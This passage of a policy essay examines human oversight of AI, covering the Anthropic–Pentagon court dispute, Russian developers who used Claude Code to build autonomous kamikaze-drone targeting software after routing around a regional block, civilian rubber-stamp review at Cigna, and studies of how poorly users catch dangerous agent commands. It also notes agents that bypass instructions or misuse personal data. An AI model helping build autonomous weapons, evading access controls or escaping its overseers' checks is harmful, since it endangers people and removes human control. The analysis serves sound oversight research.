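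On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a use of Claude in a current military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (AP, 2026).

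The two courts applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". An American company with an inconvenient contract fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

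After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue removing Claude and barring its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against the California ruling.

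### Who could have switched Claude off

The Pentagon's case originally depended on a fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence in California showed that Anthropic could not change the military's version or shut it down, because it ran on systems the company could not enter. Anthropic also could not see the Pentagon's requests, and its two prohibitions existed only in the contract. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version themselves before the military used it.

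Anthropic therefore had less power over the Pentagon's Claude than over an individual user's account. The government kept most of the controls it has over weapons, including vetting the supplier, testing the product and ordering its removal, but it did not control how Anthropic trained the next version. The majority in Washington considered it reasonable to fear that the company might design a future Claude to refuse military tasks. The Pentagon's tests would probably reveal a model that often refused, but they could miss one that refused only in rare circumstances. Tests of other companies' models have the same limit, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

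### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The government's best argument is about who is accountable for a war. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change what the military is allowed to do, but neither chooses Anthropic's executives. A commander also can't plan an operation around a supplier that may object partway through it. According to an under secretary's sworn statement, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a crucial supplier keeps control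 over lawful uses.

Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that doesn't trust a product can decline to buy it. This is a convincing objection to the penalties, since a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms doesn't normally forbid other companies to deal with that supplier. The argument doesn't settle whether the terms were wise.

The Pentagon can test whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. If the tests went badly, the Pentagon's own weapons rules should keep Claude out of autonomous weapons even without a contractual limit. The contract would matter if officials weakened those rules or ignored the results, and President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 has since ordered a revision of the rules, aimed partly at faster deployment. The limit on surveillance is harder to defend on technical grounds. If the law allows the government to learn too much about its citizens, Congress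 should change the law, although a company may reasonably refuse to take part in the meantime.

In practice, one company's refusal does very little to protect the public. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A rule that binds the government would apply no matter which company's model it bought.

A government may still insist on using a model for something its maker considers unsafe. The maker might be too cautious, since a warning also protects it from blame, but it has usually seen more of the model's failures than anyone else. Officials who overrule it should therefore at least have to record the evidence that persuaded them. They then couldn't claim that nobody had foreseen the error if the system later killed the wrong people.

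### Russian freelancers and a drone swarm

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a small group of developers in Russia, probably freelancers, had used its coding tool to build software for a swarm of autonomous kamikaze drones (drones that explode on their targets). They started in mid-May and were working on it while Anthropic was in court over autonomous weapons. They avoided the company's regional block by routing their traffic through rented servers.

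The software was meant to let the drones share information, steer towards targets by camera and give the command to explode. A small language model on board each drone would decide whether to attack, observe or return home. Anthropic found that this model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human in the loop. The developers trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine to separate "enemy" from "friendly" and used a point in the Donetsk region as their demonstration target. They ran the software in simulation and loaded code onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that a drone flew with it.

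This is close to a private version of the work that Directive 3000.09 regulates, with no state deciding whether to begin it. The developers claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies. Anthropic could not verify this claim and concluded that the developers were not a state entity. Eight of the group's nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work, so those eight would not have looked military.

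Anthropic banned the accounts, so the developers could no longer use Claude through them. But code they had already saved would still work, and a model on board a drone can run without a connection to Anthropic. In another case in the same report, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic has evidence that the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

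All of this comes from the company whose product the developers misused. It has an interest in appearing vigilant, although admitting that its safeguards missed some of the work doesn't obviously flatter it. Its six weapons-related cases include only people it caught. The problem may be growing. In an interview carried by Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said the models were worse at improving software for drones and missiles a year earlier.

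States once had some control over who could make such weapons because building them required expertise. General-purpose AI weakens that control even when every model involved is hosted, because a provider can cut off access to its model but can't take back a weapon that someone has already built with it.

### Which duties need an owner

Someone can be responsible for withdrawing a system only if they are able to. The table shows who can carry out five oversight duties, depending on where a model runs. The middle column describes an arrangement like the Pentagon's.

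| Duty | On the provider's servers | On a customer's closed system | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release or use | Provider | Provider and customer | Provider, then anyone who adopts it |
| Watch for misuse | Provider | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Shut out a dangerous user | Provider | Customer | No one, if users run their own copies |
| Correct a fault found later | Provider | Provider supplies a new version and customer installs it | Whoever runs the copy |
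| Withdraw the model everywhere | Provider | Customer, on its own systems | No one |

A regulator can reasonably require a company that hosts a model to monitor it, investigate complaints and be able to withdraw it quickly. The same requirements would accomplish almost nothing if applied to the publisher of an open-weight model after release. The publisher's duties have to come before release, when it can still decide not to publish. It should test the model with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and consider whether it could accept the worst likely use continuing indefinitely.

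A developer could also host the model for six months before publishing the weights. During that time it would see real attempts at misuse and could withdraw the model if they were serious. The delay would inconvenience researchers and governments that want their own copies. The developer would also miss misuse by people who waited until the weights were published, when nobody could monitor them.

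Deployers have to take over the duties that the provider can't perform. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can correct or remove its own copy, provided it knows which departments use the model and has another way of doing the work. A hospital that relies on a hosted model needs the same preparation because the provider or a government may withdraw the model without asking.

That leaves people who run a modified model at home and do not intend to supervise themselves. No one can enforce an oversight duty on them through the model. Governments can still prosecute them, restrict the sale of explosives and defend likely targets against drones, as they would if the attackers had written the software by hand.

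## What happened when civilian rules required human approval

Insurance claims, loan applications and criminal sentences all involve a decision that a person can approve, unlike most conversations with a chatbot. The cases come up one at a time, a contract or statute sets the standard, and the institution can assign each one to a trained person. Lawmakers have required human involvement in such decisions for years. If human involvement fails even here, the scale and vagueness of chatbot use can't be the only obstacles.

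### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents on how people should oversee the algorithms that public bodies use. Green searched for recent laws and bills, academic papers and news stories, as well as documents about two controversial kinds of American software: risk assessments for criminal courts, and a tool that helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. Twenty-three of the documents are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern the American software. Green sorted them by their main principle.

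Twenty of the policies, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. Fourteen emphasise that the person must have the discretion to disregard the software's advice. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that the person must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

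Green thinks none of these rules gives reliable protection. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Many American judges have real discretion, but they have often used it to detain defendants whom the software recommended releasing, and have tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output, which should help people oversee it, have made them trust wrong advice more.

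Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes faulty software easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if it isn't allowed to change any, judges have no reason to consult it.

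A human check can also make the nearest employee a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, their chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green surveyed what the policies require but did not measure what happened under each of them. The evidence that people oversee algorithms badly comes from separate experiments and field studies, and there are exceptions, such as Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The claim about legitimacy rests on a few well-chosen cases. They show that officials defend bad software by pointing to the person in charge of it, but not how often this leads an agency to buy it.

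### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this requirement. Its PxDx system checked each claim against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna would cover a particular test or treatment, and sent claims that didn't match to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one recalled that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

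According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, and one doctor denied 121,000. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, compared with about 20 seconds per name for the Israeli officer who described checking names from Lavender.

People could have reviewed all the claims. According to a later report republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, Cigna set its doctors a target of four minutes for a different kind of decision, whether to authorise treatment in advance. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that this was too short. At four minutes each, 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, which about 60 full-time doctors could manage in two months.

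Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many of the cheaper claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which was less than a proper review would have cost. The need for a doctor's time had therefore protected patients by making small denials unprofitable, whether or not the doctor was good at spotting mistakes. Signing in bulk removed this protection, although a doctor's name still appeared on the letter.

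Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these letters after a $350 blood test that found he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal against a PxDx denial, so complaints, which help to correct mistakes in other civilian systems, would have corrected few wrongful denials.

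Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the reviews take place after treatment. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides signed, it also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no figure of its own. Cigna said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. That may be enough for some claims, such as one with an obviously wrong code, but it would not have been enough for van Terheyden's.

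Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). At that stage he had to assume that most of what the patients alleged was true. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna interpreted this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge found that this interpretation contradicted the plans' plain language. He added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

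The judge also dismissed the patients' direct claim for unpaid benefits. Cigna's lawyers say he did so because the patients could not point to anything in their plans that entitled them to the money. According to the evidence before the court, three of the six patients had never had a claim go through PxDx. So the doctors' review may have been a sham and many of the denials may still have been correct.

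No court has yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients ask on 29 October to represent a wider class, and the schedule then in force put the trial in November 2027. Another group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut.

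### What California added to its rule

California already allowed only a physician or other competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) requires that professional to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the circumstances of the case. Software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds. Insurers must also review how well their software performs and let regulators inspect it. A health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime.

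This is an improvement on requiring a signature, because a doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file clearly hasn't considered the patients' medical histories. But the law sets only a maximum time for a decision, normally five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. It sets no minimum and doesn't limit how many cases one doctor may handle. An insurer could have its doctors open every file for 15 seconds, and it would be hard to prove that they hadn't considered the contents.

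Regulators could investigate this during their periodic inspections of health plans. They could ask for logs of which documents each reviewer opened and for how long, then have independent doctors decide a sample of the same cases. If the independent doctors would have approved a third of the claims the insurer refused, it wouldn't matter much how long the insurer's doctors had spent on them.

### When a human signature is not a decision

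Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

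The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to involve a person, even briefly. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think this probably leaves the vast majority of AI systems outside the protection. Britain's data protection authority, which Green quotes, warned early on that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubberstamped' it".

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company's software scored a loan applicant and another company signed off on the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the decision was the bank's. The bank did not know how the score was calculated,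 so it could not have explained it either.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, the applicant would lose the protection of Article 22 and have nobody to get an explanation from. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low enough.

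The ruling makes it much less useful to add a person who always follows the software. Like the evidence from Minab, it also directs attention to the step that settles the outcome, even if another organisation takes the final step. But the court did not define "strongly", so a bank that departs from the score in one case out of ten might fall on either side of the line. The ruling also does not ensure that the bank's staff depart from the score in the right cases.

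### Whether people improve on the software

The most comprehensive evidence on that question is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations lost performance on tasks that involved making a decision and gained on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. They also tended to lose performance where the AI was better than the person and to gain where the person was better, a result that Wilson and colleagues highlight.

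People with AI still did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the meta-analysis suggests that a person added to a system that is already more accurate than they are will often introduce more errors than they remove.

Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose that software decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but overturns 50 of the 900 correct decisions, the total rises to 120 errors. As the software improves, it becomes harder for the reviewer to reduce the number of errors. If the software makes only ten errors and the reviewer corrects five, review increases the total once the reviewer overturns more than five of the 990 correct decisions, or about 0.5%.

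This assumes that all errors are equally bad. If missing an error is 20 times worse than overturning a correct decision, the same reviewer could overturn up to 100 correct decisions, about 10%, before the review did more harm than good. Bombing a school is far worse than postponing a lawful strike, so human review of targeting may be justified even if it lowers the share of correct decisions. The same applies to a claim for urgent surgery, but hardly to one for a $350 blood test.

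Green criticises European guidance that treats rare disagreement between a reviewer and the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. The calculation supports this criticism, because a good reviewer should rarely disagree with accurate software. Requiring a minimum rate of disagreement would force reviewers to overturn correct decisions.

Newer experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but the researchers had written its prompts carefully, while the doctors using GPT-4 had to write their own.

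*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a later trial by Everett and colleagues, changed how doctors and a model worked together. Both gave an opinion on each case, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary reference sources. The model alone scored about 90%, which was not significantly different from the doctors who worked with it. The better design therefore recovered most of the benefit that doctors in the first trial had missed, but the results showed no sign that doctors improved on the model.

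Both trials used versions of GPT-4, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, reviewers will add less to the average decision when they work with stronger models. They could still supply facts the model doesn't have, such as how a patient looks when walking into the room.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Average results don't explain why a particular reviewer failed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to find out. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does, and argue that an overseer needs four things:

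- **Power to act.** The person can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that isn't connected to anything doesn't count.
- **Access to information.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it through. Somebody who is exhausted, or whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, may not be able to.
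- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting aim that gets in the way.

The next table applies these conditions to four of the cases above.

| Overseer | Power to act | Access to information | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors, as the patients describe them | Yes, they could refuse to sign | No, they did not open the file | Doubtful, since batches gave them no chance to attend to one claim | Doubtful, since monthly scorecards showed how fast they cleared cases |
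| Bank staff using a SCHUFA score | On paper | They saw the score but not how SCHUFA calculated it | No known problem | Mixed, since a bank mainly wants to avoid bad loans |
| American judges using risk scores | Yes | They had the case file, but a score can affect how they read it | No known problem | Mixed, if they fear blame for releasing someone who reoffends |
| London police checking face matches | Yes | They overestimated the system's accuracy | Unknown | Unknown |

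All four groups had at least formal power to act, which is the easiest condition to write into a law. The Cigna doctors lacked so many of the other conditions that no single remedy would have been enough. California's law gives reviewers the patient's file but leaves their employer in charge of their workload and targets. Sterz and colleagues warn about this kind of role conflict, in which the same person makes an organisation's decisions and is supposed to protect others from them.

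The judges are the hardest case to explain because they had authority, legal training and the case file, yet their decisions often made outcomes worse. One of the four conditions is knowing which action would reduce the risk, so someone can always say afterwards that the judges must have lacked some knowledge. The conditions are therefore a good checklist for designing a job, but an institution still has to measure whether the person in it catches errors.

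### What the person is there to do

The discussion so far treats the reviewer as someone who catches errors. The American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a person without deciding what the person is for. They distinguish nine roles. A person may correct mistakes, act as a backup when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. A person may also slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help people deal with the system. The ninth role is to stand in for human values or show that somebody has done something about a problem.

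A person who acts as a backup has to stay alert and keep practising the task, while one who gives reasons has to understand the decision but needn't be quick. At Cigna, the doctors' most valuable role may have been to slow denials down, which was not written into the rule. If lawmakers had recognised that role, they could have protected it directly by capping how many denials a doctor may sign in a day.

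As with weapons, dignity or legitimacy can justify a human decision even where software is more accurate. Green criticises oversight policies but accepts that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context, and cites research in which people found it dehumanising for an algorithm to evaluate them. A mother who may lose custody of her child has good reason to want to explain herself to someone who can understand her and change the outcome, which even an excellent prediction wouldn't let her do.

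The argument for a human decision is weaker when an insurer is deciding whether to cover a blood test. Van Terheyden wanted Cigna to pay the bill, and correct software would have served him better than a sympathetic doctor who got it wrong. If human decisions produce 20 more errors in every 1,000 cases, 20 more people get a wrong decision so that all 1,000 can have a human one. That may be worth it in custody cases, but lawmakers who accept the extra errors should say so openly and not claim that requiring a human improves accuracy. For some decisions, they could let the people affected choose between a human and software.

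A reviewer who is there to protect a person's dignity must listen to that person as well as get the answer right. Doctors who sign denials in batches do neither. Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look better than it is. They suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. They don't measure how common humanwashing is, but it can harm patients. Someone who sees a doctor's signature on a letter like van Terheyden's may assume that a doctor has considered the case, and pay the bill. A patient who was told that software had refused the claim would have more reason to appeal, and in Europe could often demand that a person look at it.

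## Military practices that carry over to civilian AI

Armed forces exercise much of their control over a weapon before anyone approves an attack or after the attack is over. They restrict where the weapon may operate, test it, train its crew and investigate when it hits the wrong target. Civilian organisations can copy much of this even where human approval has failed. But each practice depends on a condition, and a company that uses an AI agent meets more of these conditions than the provider of a consumer chatbot or the publisher of an open-weight model.

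### Limits and tests before use

Limits on an AI system's task, tools and time work if somebody knows the task in advance and something outside the system can enforce them. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies to make a forbidden tool unavailable to an agent rather than just tell the agent not to use it, because agents can bypass or "forget" such instructions.

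Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy technology, limits its own payroll agent in this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them. The limit on the total would stop a huge overpayment, but not a run that paid one employee £500 too much and another £500 too little.

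A test is most useful if it resembles the real setting and includes the people who will operate the system. The Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to verify, before US forces field an autonomous weapon, that the weapon's controls and training let operators exercise proper judgment. They must also verify that someone will monitor for later changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

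Google and three Singaporean agencies, including IMDA, took a similar approach to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. One task was to help people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed that it had to use all the information it had. A test that only checked whether the form was complete would have missed this.

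Singapore's government technology agency then tested coding agents further in real work. It gave them first to its own developers, for low-risk systems only and without connections to outside tools, and is now extending them to other agencies. A chatbot provider can also release a feature gradually, but it can't test every use with every user in advance, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

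### Training, stopping and a second person

To train people in when to distrust a system, an employer must be able to make them attend and must know how the system tends to fail. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, includes training to recognise signs of failure among the human responsibilities for autonomous weapons. X0PA, a company that sells AI recruitment agents, teaches recruiters that its agents can misread unusual careers and are less reliable on applicants with little recorded history. Recruiters can apply that warning immediately, for example when a former ballet dancer applies for an office job.

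IMDA adds that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so overseers shouldn't accept an action just because the explanation sounds sensible. It also worries that staff will forget how to do the work themselves, which would make it harder for them to spot the agent's mistakes or take over when it breaks down. Chatbot providers can display warnings, but they can't make members of the public practise doing the work themselves.

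A stop function works only if someone notices the problem in time and has the authority to act. It also matters what the system does if nobody answers. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco imagines a drone requesting permission to strike a vehicle that will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. Its designers have in effect treated the lack of an answer as approval, so with one second left, while the operator is still thinking, the drone fires and kills six civilians.

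IMDA recommends the opposite for agents, which should not act if the supervisor is unreachable. Waiting usually does a company little harm, since most suppliers can wait until Monday for their money, but it could be disastrous for a missile-defence crew. Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done, for example with an invoice marked as paid but no money sent, so the company needs a procedure for finishing or reversing the work.

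It may make sense to require two people for the most serious actions. The US military, for example, doesn't let anyone work on a nuclear weapon alone. Using two people doubles the labour, so it suits rare actions, and it adds little if the second person trusts the first without checking. Companies already require two people for large bank transfers. Someone using a chatbot at home has no colleague to ask, but an AI provider can have two employees review a possible threat to life.

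### Records and shared responsibility

Investigators need a noticeable incident, a reliable log and access to both. The Hoover Institution essay recommends the aviation industry's approach. After a crash, investigators work out whether the user or the technology failed, then go through the logs to find who was responsible for the poor training or the faulty part. IMDA wants agents' failures recorded in logs that nobody can delete, and wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to a person or department. If an agent used an employee's login, the log might not show which of them had sent an email.

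Consumer chats also leave transcripts, but reading them is intrusive, and the harm may happen outside the chat. With an open-weight model, there may be no log unless the person running it chose to keep one.

People can share responsibility for a system across its whole life, provided each person is identifiable and has real power over their part. Trabucco divides responsibility by stage for autonomous weapons, and PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, does much the same for an agent that drafts internal reports. At PwC, the business owner is responsible for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on access, a technical team builds and monitors the agent, and employees check the drafts they use.

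With this, an investigator knows whom to ask about each kind of mistake. But the employee at the end still has to check whether the draft is accurate and complete, and could become a moral crumple zone if the firm allows too little time for that check. Trabucco also explicitly avoids claiming that decisions made over a weapon's life add up to meaningful human control.

| Practice | Condition | Consumer chat | Agents inside organisations | Open-weight models |
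|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on task, tools and time | Someone knows the task, and software can enforce the limits | Partly: the provider controls the tools but doesn't know the task | Yes | Organisations can set limits; private users can remove them |
| Realistic tests with operators | Testers know the setting and the people | Partly: the provider can test common uses | Yes | The publisher tests before release; each adopter must test its own version |
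| Training in when to distrust | An employer can require it and knows the system's faults | No, only warnings | Yes | Only in organisations |
| Stop function and authority | Someone notices in time and may act | Partly: users can leave, but may see no reason to | Yes | Only whoever runs the copy |
| Second person | Grave actions are rare, and the second judgment is independent | Rarely, as when staff review a threat | Yes | Only in organisations |
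| Records and investigation | There is an incident, a log and an investigator with access | Partly: harm may be invisible, and transcripts are private | Yes | Only if whoever runs the copy keeps logs |
| Responsibility across design, approval and use | Each person is identifiable and controls their part | Partly: nobody stands between provider and user | Yes, if contracts cover the suppliers | Weak: publisher, modifier and user may be strangers |

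### An agent with access to payments and email

AI agents inside organisations fit the military model best because they take actions that an employer can count, such as paying an invoice or deleting a file. Some of these actions cannot be undone, so the employer has a reason to check them beforehand. The employer can also set rules for the agent and the staff who use it.

Suppose a furniture wholesaler gives an agent access to its bank account and the accounts department's mailbox. On a typical day, the agent sends 100 emails and pays 50 invoices. The company could divide up its actions like this:

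| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read email, match invoices to orders, prepare drafts | Limits and logs | Nothing leaves the company; the agent sees only one mailbox |
| Send a known customer a routine answer, such as a delivery date | Limits and logs | A mistake is cheap to correct |
| Send an email that makes a promise, admits fault or contains personal data | One person approves | The promise may be binding, and nobody can take back the data |
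| Pay an approved supplier up to £500 a week for goods that have arrived | Limits and logs, with a cap of £5,000 a day for all suppliers | Losses are small, and an honest supplier will return the money |
| Pay an approved supplier more than that | One person approves | A mistake could be costly |
| Pay a new bank account | Two people approve, and one phones the supplier on a known number | A fraudster may have sent the account details |
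| Delete records or change its own limits | Blocked | The agent doesn't need to, and it could hide a mistake |

The £500 limit applies to each supplier's weekly total because otherwise the agent could pay a £2,000 invoice in four parts without approval. With the daily cap, a fault in these small payments that went unnoticed for three days could cost at most £15,000.

IMDA lists payments and sent messages among the irreversible actions for which companies might require approval. If the wholesaler required approval for all of them, staff would have to check 150 actions a day, which would take seven and a half hours at three minutes each. Suppose instead that, under the rules in the table, only ten emails and eight payments need approval, and one of the payments needs a second check because it goes to a new account. Staff would then make 19 checks, taking just under an hour. They would also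 have more reason to pay attention, since each request would involve something unusual.

Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, has divided its internal IT requests in a similar way. Its agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos classifies the first group as fully reversible, which seems optimistic for password resets. If the agent reset a password for an impostor, the company could change it again, but the impostor might already have read what was in the account.

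### How well people approve an agent's actions

The wholesaler's rules assume that staff will check the few requests they receive. The best data on whether people check requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which used to ask the user's permission for each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests and began a quarter of sessions with the requests switched off.

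An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. If three commands in 100 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. A reviewer who approves all three dangerous commands and refuses three harmless ones will also approve 97. To tell the two reviewers apart, a researcher has to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic paid for a study with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after they had answered 50 or more requests.

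The company also ran the same commands through a classifier that automatically checks an agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 commands, or 89%. The testers refused six that it would have allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total only to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with the classifier, a change that took effect for many users in August 2026. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

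Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic searched sessions that its safety systems had flagged for seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. It found them in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose between the two modes and may have used them for different tasks, and because an AI model judged how harmful the actions were.

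People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

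Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Users' reasons for interrupting also justify some caution about Anthropic's interpretation. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, while 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

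That might be as often as the agent needs correcting. The figures don't show how many errors users missed or whether their interruptions improved the work. They also don't prove that experience caused the change, since people who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it.

Users were much more demanding about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented before starting work. A developer may reject a safe plan because it is ugly or too slow, so this rate doesn't measure how well people notice danger, but it does show that many of them read the plan and judged it. A plan resembles a proposed target more than a single command does, because the reviewer can judge what the agent is trying to achieve. Researchers could put a dangerous step into some plans and count how many reviewers object.

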